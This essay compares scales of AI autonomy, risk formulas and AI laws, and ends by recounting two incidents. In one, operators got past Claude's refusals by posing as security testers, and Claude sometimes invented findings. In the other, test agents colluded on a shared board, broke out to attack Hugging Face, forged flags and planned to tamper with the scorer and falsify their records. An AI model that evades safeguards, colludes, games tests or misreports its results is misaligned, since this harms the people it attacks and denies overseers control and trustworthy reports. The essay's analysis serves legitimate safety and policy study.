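A system's aims are hard to test, but whoever installs it can usually find out which of its actions a person has to approve. This makes autonomy an attractive criterion, under which a system is dangerous if it acts without human control. Applying the criterion requires some agreement on what counts as control, and the main scales of autonomy define it differently.

### Autonomy and agency

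*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes two definitions of autonomy. The roboticist George Bekey defined it as the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that a program lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns.

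These definitions differ on chess programs. Nobody steered Deep Blue or AlphaZero during a game, so both were autonomous in Bekey's sense. But Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge that people had put into it, while AlphaZero learned by self-play, so AlphaZero was far more autonomous in the textbook's sense. Bekey's definition is more useful for judging danger because it concerns whether anyone is there to stop a mistake.

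Many writers use "agency" for much the same thing, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that the term "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. Chan and colleagues don't draw a line between agents and other programs. They name four marks that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

1. Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
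2. Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
3. Goal-directedness: it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
4. Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

Someone writing a literature review with a search engine has to think of queries, read the papers and write the review, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. On their account, many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they work only inside the factory and affect only the product.

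*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses access to tools to distinguish autonomy from agency. A program that does calculations in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

### Four ways to grade it

Engineers defined levels of automation long before anyone sold AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that can serve as a basis for regulation.

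In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) treat autonomy separately from performance. They rate AlphaZero "superhuman narrow AI" because it outperforms every person at a limited set of tasks. A separate scale describes how people and AI share a task, with the AI as a tool (level 1), consultant, collaborator, expert or agent (level 5). Training with a chess engine is level 3. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but designers and users can still choose a lower one.

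Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role. To show that developers can choose the level, they imagine a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI, and an agent whose model and tools stay the same at every level.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent offers search terms and summaries |
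| 2 | Collaborator | They divide up a shared plan, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks the user for direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only about obstacles, such as a login page, or to approve important steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or press an emergency off-switch |

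*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels of autonomy used for cars into a scale from A.0 (no autonomy) to A.5 (full autonomy), and treats autonomy as one of four dimensions of a system. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its levels on how much the model controls the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At each higher level, the model makes a further decision, first which branch of the program to run, then which tool to use, then whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

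The scales differ on AlphaGo and Devin, a programming agent sold by Cognition. Feng and colleagues graded Devin themselves, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded AlphaGo. The other entries apply each paper's definitions.

| Scale | AlphaGo during a match | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Strong on three marks, with almost no direct impact | Strong on all four |
| Morris and colleagues | Unclear, because nobody shares the task with it | 4, if it leads and a person gives guidance |
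| Feng and colleagues | 5, because people can only watch it or stop it | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | A.3 or A.4, depending on how often it needs a person |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Below the top, because it writes no code | Top, because it writes and runs code |

AlphaGo is more autonomous than Devin on Feng and colleagues' scale and less autonomous on Mitchell and colleagues'. Part of the disagreement is about where the task begins and ends. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo only a 3 because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical problems, but this human involvement doesn't matter to someone who looks only at the choice of moves.

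Even "fully autonomous" has no settled meaning. Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at their top level can identify when to consult people, while the user of an agent at Feng and colleagues' top level has no way to contribute. A law that banned "level 5" AI would therefore have to specify which scale applies.

Feng and colleagues also define autonomy by how developers design an agent to operate. If an agent finds a way around an approval step, its designed level stays the same even though it now has more freedom than its designers intended. The level therefore cannot be used to detect such out-of-scope actions.

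### Fewer chances to catch a mistake

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give a system more control. An agent that can spend money from someone's bank account can also empty the account. Steps that each look safe may cause harm together, and an early mistake can affect every later step.

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to finish a job and has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step. If nobody checks its work, the chance of at least one uncaught mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. A reviewer who examines every step and catches four mistakes out of five reduces that chance to 1 − 0.998²⁰, or 4%. If the reviewer examines only half the steps, the chance is 11%.

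Mitchell and colleagues give a real example of people checking a machine's output. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only when people compared different warning systems. The incident is good evidence for keeping a person between a fallible machine and an irreversible decision, but it does not show an autonomous system doing harm, because the computers had no power to launch anything.

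Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. They consider the objection that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that people should keep some control over such a system too.

It is less clear what they want to ban. Their text describes fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels requires only that the model create and execute new code. Under the table's definition, the ban would cover a programming assistant that writes code and runs it inside a sealed test environment. The text's narrower description is easier to defend, because code that can override human control is much more worrying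 than code in general.

Keeping a person involved helps only if that person pays attention. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", where users approve whatever the agent proposes, and about agents that exploit this to get risky actions approved. If the reviewer in the example gets bored and catches only one mistake in five, the chance that a mistake gets through rises from 4% to 15%, even though a person still approves every step. Feng and colleagues add that users can make the result worse when the material is too complex for them to understand.

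### Harmless machines that work alone, and dangerous ones that don't

Autonomy is not sufficient for serious danger. AlphaZero plays without human help, and a robotic mower can cut a lawn all summer unsupervised. The mower could injure a foot or a hedgehog, but the damage would be small and local.

Autonomy is not necessary for an AI system to be dangerous either. A chatbot that answers one question and waits for the next has little autonomy on any of the scales, yet its answer may explain how to make an explosive. The scales based on user involvement are especially weak here because they treat the user as a safeguard. A level 1 agent is entirely under its user's control, which makes it dangerous if the user is a terrorist.

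Requiring a user's approval may not reduce the risk much when the agent does most of the work. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that must wait for its user to click "approve". Some company safety frameworks would treat only the level 5 agent as crossing a threshold, although the risks are similar if users readily click. Autonomy makes misuse worse in one respect, because a criminal who doesn't have to supervise each attack can run many at once.

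Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate each system on autonomy and on three dimensions that a grade for autonomy leaves out: its efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its generality.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
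| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same score for autonomy, but Claude scores two points higher on everything else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link the level of risk mainly to efficacy. They think full autonomy is undesirable unless a system's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and its behavior is reliably aligned with what people want.

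Their efficacy score also has problems. For any system that can act at all, it equals a number from 1 to 3 for how much the system can change its environment, plus 0, 1 or 2 depending on whether that environment is simulated, reached through people, or physical. A mower makes small changes to a physical environment, so it scores 1 + 2 = 3. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 because it acts only through the people who read its answers. The mower therefore ranks above a chatbot that millions of people might ask for advice, including advice on how to hurt someone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough guides and say the weights may need adjusting.

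### Useful AI that isn't an agent

If autonomy adds risk, developers could try to build powerful systems without it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) think the greatest danger comes from combining agency with superhuman capability. Like Omohundro, they think that an agent is likely to try to preserve itself and gain power, and that a more capable one would be more likely to succeed. They can't say how probable a catastrophe is, but they argue that its severity justifies precaution.

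Their alternative is "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world instead of acting on it. One part would produce theories that account for the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, such as how likely a drug is to cause liver damage.

Even a forecast can influence events. If a trusted system predicts that a candidate will lose, her supporters may not vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect. They would also keep its training objective independent of what happens in the real world, so that the system couldn't score better by changing events.

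Scientist AI could also supervise agents. Before an agent acted, it would estimate

P(harm | action),

the probability of harm given that action, and block the action if the number exceeded a limit that people had set. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, an agent could send a routine email but not a command with a 1 in 500 chance of shutting down a hospital's computers.

This is a research plan, and its safety depends partly on how people use the result. A short program could ask the system which action is most likely to achieve some goal, take that action, and repeat. Together, the program and the system would be an agent, even if neither was one alone. A system that only answers questions could also give a poisoner the information he wants, unless something blocks the answer.

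Eric Drexler made a broader case against the need for agents in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services, each doing a limited task with limited resources. One service might design a bridge, another might look for faults in the design, and a person would decide whether to build it. Services could also automate AI research, so rapid progress would not require a single machine that improves itself. Drexler did not rule out agents for particular jobs, but he denied that general intelligence has to take the form of an agent.

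The usual reply is that delegating decisions to AI systems gives a competitive advantage. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools that wait for human decisions will lose to agents that decide faster, and that systems learn better when they can choose their own actions. Chan and colleagues see strong economic and military incentives to build more agentic systems. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, the business software company Salesforce aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025.

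This reply shows only that companies may go on to build agents, not that Drexler's services would be less useful or less safe. Events since 2019 mostly support the reply, because the leading companies have moved from chatbots to agents. A bank or hospital may still prefer a limited service if it has to pay for an agent's mistakes.

### What a time horizon measures

People often cite METR's time horizons as evidence that AI systems are becoming more autonomous. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI models to do without help. METR's time horizon works like AISI's, but for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time instead of 80%. METR estimates it by fitting the curve

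P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.7, a model with a time horizon of 60 minutes completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

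METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and METR has too few tasks near 16 hours to estimate longer horizons reliably. If an estimate rested on only five 16-hour tasks, with β at 0.7, a model that completed two of them would have a time horizon of about 11 hours, and one that completed three would have a horizon of about 24 hours. METR also described its June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

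A time horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. The model may finish much sooner. METR leaves every model unsupervised during the tests, so the models differ in how often they succeed, not in how much freedom they have. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accordingly use task length as a stand-in for the complexity of a system's goals, which they keep separate from autonomy. The measure still matters for autonomy because an owner has a reason to stop checking every hour on a model that can finish a day's work.

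Feng and colleagues propose testing autonomy more directly. An agent would first try a set of tasks alone, and testers would then gradually add human help until it succeeded. An agent that needed less help would get a higher autonomy level. An agent that its developers had told to wait for approval would fail the first round however capable it was, so the test takes account of design. But a stronger model also needs less help, and any agent needs more help with harder tasks, so this test too measures capability along with autonomy.

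## Definitions that combine capability, intent and autonomy

Tests of autonomy also measure capability, and neither property alone makes a system dangerous. Many definitions therefore use several criteria, but they differ in which ones they include and how they combine them. A definition that requires a system to meet every criterion covers far fewer systems than one that requires it to meet at least one.

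### Property X

Matteucci and colleagues think the most worrying systems combine high capability with "Property X", their name for a cluster of traits that includes agency, long-term planning and strategic awareness (understanding the world in terms of power and influence). Property X overlaps with two of the three criteria, autonomy and the system's own intent. It leaves out human intent, because the paper treats a malicious operator as a separate source of risk.

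The paper compares the problem to power generation. A country does little damage to the climate if it generates little electricity, even from coal, or if it generates a lot from clean sources. The damage comes from generating a lot with high carbon emissions. Capability is like the amount of electricity, and Property X is like the emissions. Perfect carbon capture would be like solving the alignment problem, which means making a system's aims reliably match what people want.

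The two properties can also increase each other. A system that seeks power will try to become more capable, and a more capable system probably has a better model of the world, which could increase its strategic awareness.

Matteucci and colleagues rated several systems for Property X.

| System | What it does | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicts the shapes of proteins | None or low | No agency or long-term planning, and a narrow subject |
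| ChatGPT | Answers questions and writes text | Low to medium | No agency or strategic planning, but it may model its users' preferences |
| CICERO | Plays Diplomacy | Medium | It plans strategically, but only within one game |
| GATO | Plays video games, describes images and controls a robot arm | High | It plans and shows strategic awareness in many domains |

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment in 2023, not on measurements. They expect other experts to give similar ratings but did not test this, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet measure Property X directly.

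GATO's rating is surprisingly higher than CICERO's, given that CICERO is the system that misled human opponents. GATO scores higher because it works in many domains. But the paper also counts generality as part of capability, so a wide range of skills raises a system's score on both scales. GATO's high rating does not mean it was dangerous, since the definition also requires high capability.

Testing for Property X would be intrusive and expensive, so Matteucci and colleagues suggest that regulators first look for signs of high capability, such as the amount of computation used in training, and run the full test only on systems that show them. If the signs are reliable, this saves effort without missing any system the definition covers. However, Matteucci and colleagues deliberately exclude hazardous systems that are low in Property X. Their definition would not cover the search program that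 listed 40,000 toxic compounds, for example, because it had no more agency than AlphaFold.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The initials spell AGI, and he proposes the combination as a clearer meaning for that term. He gives a test for each property:

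- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out complex real-world actions or tasks with many steps without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide range of uses, can do tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

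This scheme divides capability into two parts and does not treat intent separately. Designers' intent still affects the test for generality, because a system gets credit for tasks its makers did not train it to do.

Aguirre uses the three properties in two rules. The first is strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if nobody can prove the developer was careless. Courts already apply strict liability to explosives and wild animals, and Aguirre would extend it to AI systems that are strong in all three properties. A developer could avoid it by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, uses relatively little computation, or is guaranteed to be safe and controllable.

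The second rule counts how many of the properties are strong.

| Strong properties | Requirement before training | Requirement before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| One | None | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |

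A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Aguirre adds a top tier for any model that exceeds 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 operations per second in use, and would prohibit these models until countries agreed to lift the limit.

Safety researchers also classify safeguards by whether they limit a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence. Sandboxing limits autonomy by restricting what an agent can affect, and using a weaker model for simple jobs limits intelligence. Machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, is classed as a limit on generality. It fits that category badly, because a model that can no longer explain how to culture viruses can still do thousands of other things. Unlearning is more accurately described as removing an unwanted capability, which current methods do not do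 reliably.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose a system scores 1 for each property that is strong and 0 for each that is weak. Aguirre's tiers then depend on the sum

A + G + I,

and strict liability depends on the product

A × G × I,

which is 1 only if all three scores are 1. The table below follows his examples and assumes that playing games does not count as autonomy in the real world.

| System | A | G | I | Sum | Product |
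|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AlphaFold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An expert virology system that only answers questions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MuZero, which learns many games without being told the rules | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| An agent that can do most professional work alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The two rules also give different results when the properties come in degrees. A system that scores 0.6 on all three properties and one that scores 1, 0.8 and 0 both have a sum of 1.8, but their products are 0.216 and 0. Under multiplication, a system that scores 0 on any one property is rated as not dangerous at all.

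Multiplying the properties has a clear advantage over adding them, because extra autonomy then matters in proportion to what the system can do. If danger were a sum, making a lawnmower more autonomous would add as much danger as doing the same to an expert hacking program. Multiplication also explains why the chess engine and the mower are practically harmless, since each is close to zero on at least one property.

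Multiplying the scores gives the virology system a zero, even though a terrorist might use its answers to start a pandemic. Adding them ranks it level with AlphaFold and below a program that plays games. Aguirre concedes that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. Both formulas fail because they have no term for the user, who can supply the autonomy and the harmful purpose that the system lacks.

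A score of zero on one property can also be temporary. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that isn't easy to turn into an agent. Suppose a question-answering model scores 0.9 for both generality and intelligence but 0.1 for autonomy, giving a product of 0.081. If someone connects it to a short program that carries out its suggestions, and its autonomy rises to 0.8, the product rises to 0.648. Aguirre's definitions partly allow for this, because they count a system as passive only if it would stay passive after modest changes.

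A better formula would treat misuse and unwanted behavior as separate routes to harm:

danger = C × (M + A × P).

C is the system's capability to do serious harm, M is how easily someone with a harmful purpose could get its help, A is its autonomy, and P is its propensity to do things people don't want, whether by mistake or in pursuit of an aim. All the scores are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| System | C | M | A | P | Danger |
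|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology system, open to everyone | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| The same system, open only to vetted scientists | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Highly capable agent with vetted users | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.152 |
| Robotic mower | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

When M is zero, the formula is close to the product of capability and agent-like traits that Matteucci and colleagues propose. The formula is still crude because it ignores, for example, the extra help that autonomy gives criminals. But it no longer rates a system as safe just because the system never acts alone.

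### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's law on the most advanced AI models, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), also treats misuse and autonomous conduct as separate sources of harm. The governor approved it on September 29, 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning.

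According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that meets two conditions. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses, and the model must do at least one of three things in it.

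| What the model does | Capability | Intent | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Stated | Not mentioned | Not needed |
| Carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight | Implied | Only by comparison with a human | Stated |
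| Evades the control of its developer or user | Implied | Not mentioned | Implied |

The law joins these clauses with "or", so a system needs to meet only one of them. A virology system can meet the first without any autonomy, and an agent that escapes its developer's control can meet the third even if nobody intended it to. The law also excludes some risks from information that people can already get elsewhere, so the first clause mostly covers risks the model adds.

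In the wording that Counsel Stack reproduces, the second clause depends on what crime an act would be "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This avoids saying that a machine can intend a crime. But murder normally requires a certain state of mind, and a person who kills 60 people by accident is not a murderer. A court might therefore have to decide what state of mind to attribute to the hypothetical human. Cyberattacks don't raise this problem, because the law lists them separately.

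The clauses also leave out some attacks that humans control. Suppose a criminal directs a model through every step of a cyberattack on a hospital, and 60 patients die. The model doesn't help with a listed weapon, evade its user or act without meaningful human supervision. On a literal reading, this isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even though as many people die as if the model had acted alone. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to the attacker.

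SB 53 requires that the risk be "foreseeable," so a danger that no reasonable developer could have foreseen appears to fall outside its definition, however serious it is. Yet Norbert Wiener worried most about strategies that designers did not foresee. The requirement makes sense in a law that tells companies what to prepare for, since nobody can plan for a danger they cannot anticipate, but it would make less sense in a definition of what is dangerous.

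SB 53 deals with a model's conduct more directly in its definition of a "critical safety incident". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* lists four kinds. Three involve actual harm, such as death or injury after a loss of control. The fourth occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This clause concerns a model's behavior rather than its capabilities, and it applies even if nobody is hurt.

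The fourth clause does not cover deception during a test designed to bring it out. If it did, companies might avoid running such tests. The disadvantage of this exclusion is that such a test may be the first place anyone sees a system's tendency to deceive.

The version of New York's RAISE Act under discussion in autumn 2025, before its final amendments, took a narrower approach to causation than California's wording. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a thousand deaths, the risk is foreseeable and surely material, which fits California's wording, but few people would call the deaths probable.

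### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses all three criteria, but for different purposes. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", among other features. Autonomy therefore helps determine whether a system counts as AI, not whether it is dangerous. A tool that sorts photographs and an agent that runs a business for a month can both meet this part of the definition.

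The Act addresses the designers' intent through the term "intended purpose", which means the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The definition relies on written statements, so a regulator doesn't have to find out what the designers privately hoped. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior.

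Classifying an AI system by its intended purpose works well for one that screens job applicants but badly for a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance. The EU AI Act therefore classifies general-purpose models mainly by capability. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, such a model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

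A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about 6 operations for each parameter and each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just below the EU's threshold. Doubling the number of parameters would put it above. California's threshold is ten times as high as the EU's.

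The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative. It covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a leading model may no longer qualify under this definition when a better one comes out, although it can do as much harm as before. The presumption based on training computation limits this effect because its threshold is absolute and the amount of computation already used to train a model does not decrease.

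The European Commission says the set of models with systemic risk may change as the technology advances and society adapts. Adaptation is a good reason to relax the rules for a model whose main danger is finding software flaws that people have since fixed. It is a weaker reason when the danger is a new biological virus, because vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than software patches.

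The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) includes "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models" among the Act's examples of risk, alongside easier development of chemical and biological weapons. The phrase combines autonomy with a departure from designers' intent. But these examples are not conditions for classifying a model, so a model that only answers questions can get the same classification as an equally capable agent.

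Once something has gone wrong, the Act classifies it by its outcome. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to harms such as a death or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This is broader than Summers and Coronado's definition of a Killer AI, and it avoids the difficulty they face in deciding what counts as direct.

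### Thresholds that companies set

SB 53 lets large developers set the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework that describes these thresholds, which may have several tiers, and explains how the company applies safeguards based on the results of assessing its models against them.

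This requirement concerns capability, even though two of the three clauses in the definition of catastrophic risk concern conduct. That is reasonable for a first check, since a model inclined to evade control but without the skill to do so poses little threat. But a capability threshold cannot distinguish between two equally skilled models if one follows instructions and the other tries to get around them. The company would need separate evidence of how each model tends to behave.

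OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity is an example of a capability threshold. The rating depends on what the model can do, so it would apply whether OpenAI planned that level of skill or discovered it by accident.

Thresholds that companies choose for themselves are hard to compare. Suppose two companies use the same hacking test, but one sets its threshold at 20% of tasks completed and the other at 60%. A model that completes 40% would need extra safeguards only at the first company. Publishing the thresholds at least lets outsiders see the difference.

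Companies' other public documents provide little evidence about how they define danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined documents from 200 of the world's largest companies in *Unmitigated?*. One risk they looked for was "dangerous capabilities", meaning that AI systems acquire abilities that enable mass harm, such as conducting cyberattacks, deceiving people or spreading copies of themselves. Almost none of the companies acknowledged this risk, although 272 experts in a related survey had ranked it among the most severe for 2025 to 2030.

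Even among companies in the sample that develop general-purpose AI, only 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment, while 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination. The sample includes only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out several developers of the most capable models. A company may also manage a risk without writing about it publicly.

### Why the rules don't depend on what designers expected

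None of these legal definitions makes a model dangerous simply because it is more capable than its developer expected. The closest is the EU's definition of a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that affects whether the system meets the rules or changes its intended purpose. An ability that the model already had at release but that someone discovers later would not normally count, because the system has not changed.

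One reason to leave developers' expectations out of the definition is that companies could misstate them, as the homework tutor's developer does by claiming to have wanted a superintelligence. If a law imposed extra duties on the developer of any model that scored more than 10 percentage points above the developer's forecast on a hacking test, a developer that honestly forecast 40% would face those duties if its model scored 55%. A competitor with an identical model could avoid them by forecasting 70%.

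An absolute threshold is also easier to check, because an inspector can examine records of computation or compare a test result with a fixed number without knowing what the designers intended. A company can also estimate computation before training begins, when there is no model to test. Aguirre favors limits on computation partly because people can measure and verify it, though he calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

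These proxies can fail in both directions. A model trained with a huge amount of computation may be mediocre, while a smaller model trained on better data may be more capable. Training methods also improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10^25 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, far below the EU's threshold, with its abilities unchanged. The Act allows for this by requiring the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary.

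Lawmakers in the EU and California acknowledge that dangerous models may fall below their thresholds. The European Commission says such a model may still pose systemic risks because of its reach or the software around it. California's legislature found that less advanced models, or models from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation (reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025).

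A developer's expectations can still help it decide when to look more closely. A model that scores 55% when its developer forecast 40% may have other abilities that the developer underestimated, which is a good reason to run more tests. Any new safeguards should depend on the results of those tests, not on how far the score exceeded the forecast.

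## How the criteria judge seven systems

Samuel's checkers program, AlphaZero, the hide-and-seek agents, CICERO and the reasoning models that tampered with chess games in 2025 all surpassed, surprised or disobeyed someone, but none did damage outside a game. But in 2025, spies used Anthropic's Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

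### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

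The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small jobs for groups of Claude agents. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the operators pretended to be security firms testing their clients' defenses. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The agents explored the targets' networks, found weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they collected by its value as intelligence. Anthropic does not say how many agents took part.

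Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. They made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's announcement of the report. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal. The operators were therefore approvers on Feng and colleagues' scale, which corresponds to autonomy level 4 out of 5.

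The operators set the campaign's purpose. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude had an aim beyond finishing the jobs, which it had reason to believe were defensive tests. It often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. The attack used mostly standard tools that anyone can download, but it was new in how little human labor it needed.

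Outsiders cannot easily check the figure of 80 to 90%, which rests on Anthropic's analysis of its own records. Anthropic has already corrected another number in its announcement, which first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is far slower but still faster than any human team.

### The Hugging Face break-in

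The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The test used ExploitGym, the collection of 898 software flaws on which Anthropic had also tested Claude Mythos Preview. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were told that getting in any other way would count as failure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

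Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a software store that all the agents could reach. Other agents found the request and began using the store as a message board. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the board by July 13, and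 about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, and submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI's version made no such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to get past one by substituting easier targets, tampering with the scorer or falsifying their own records. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others.

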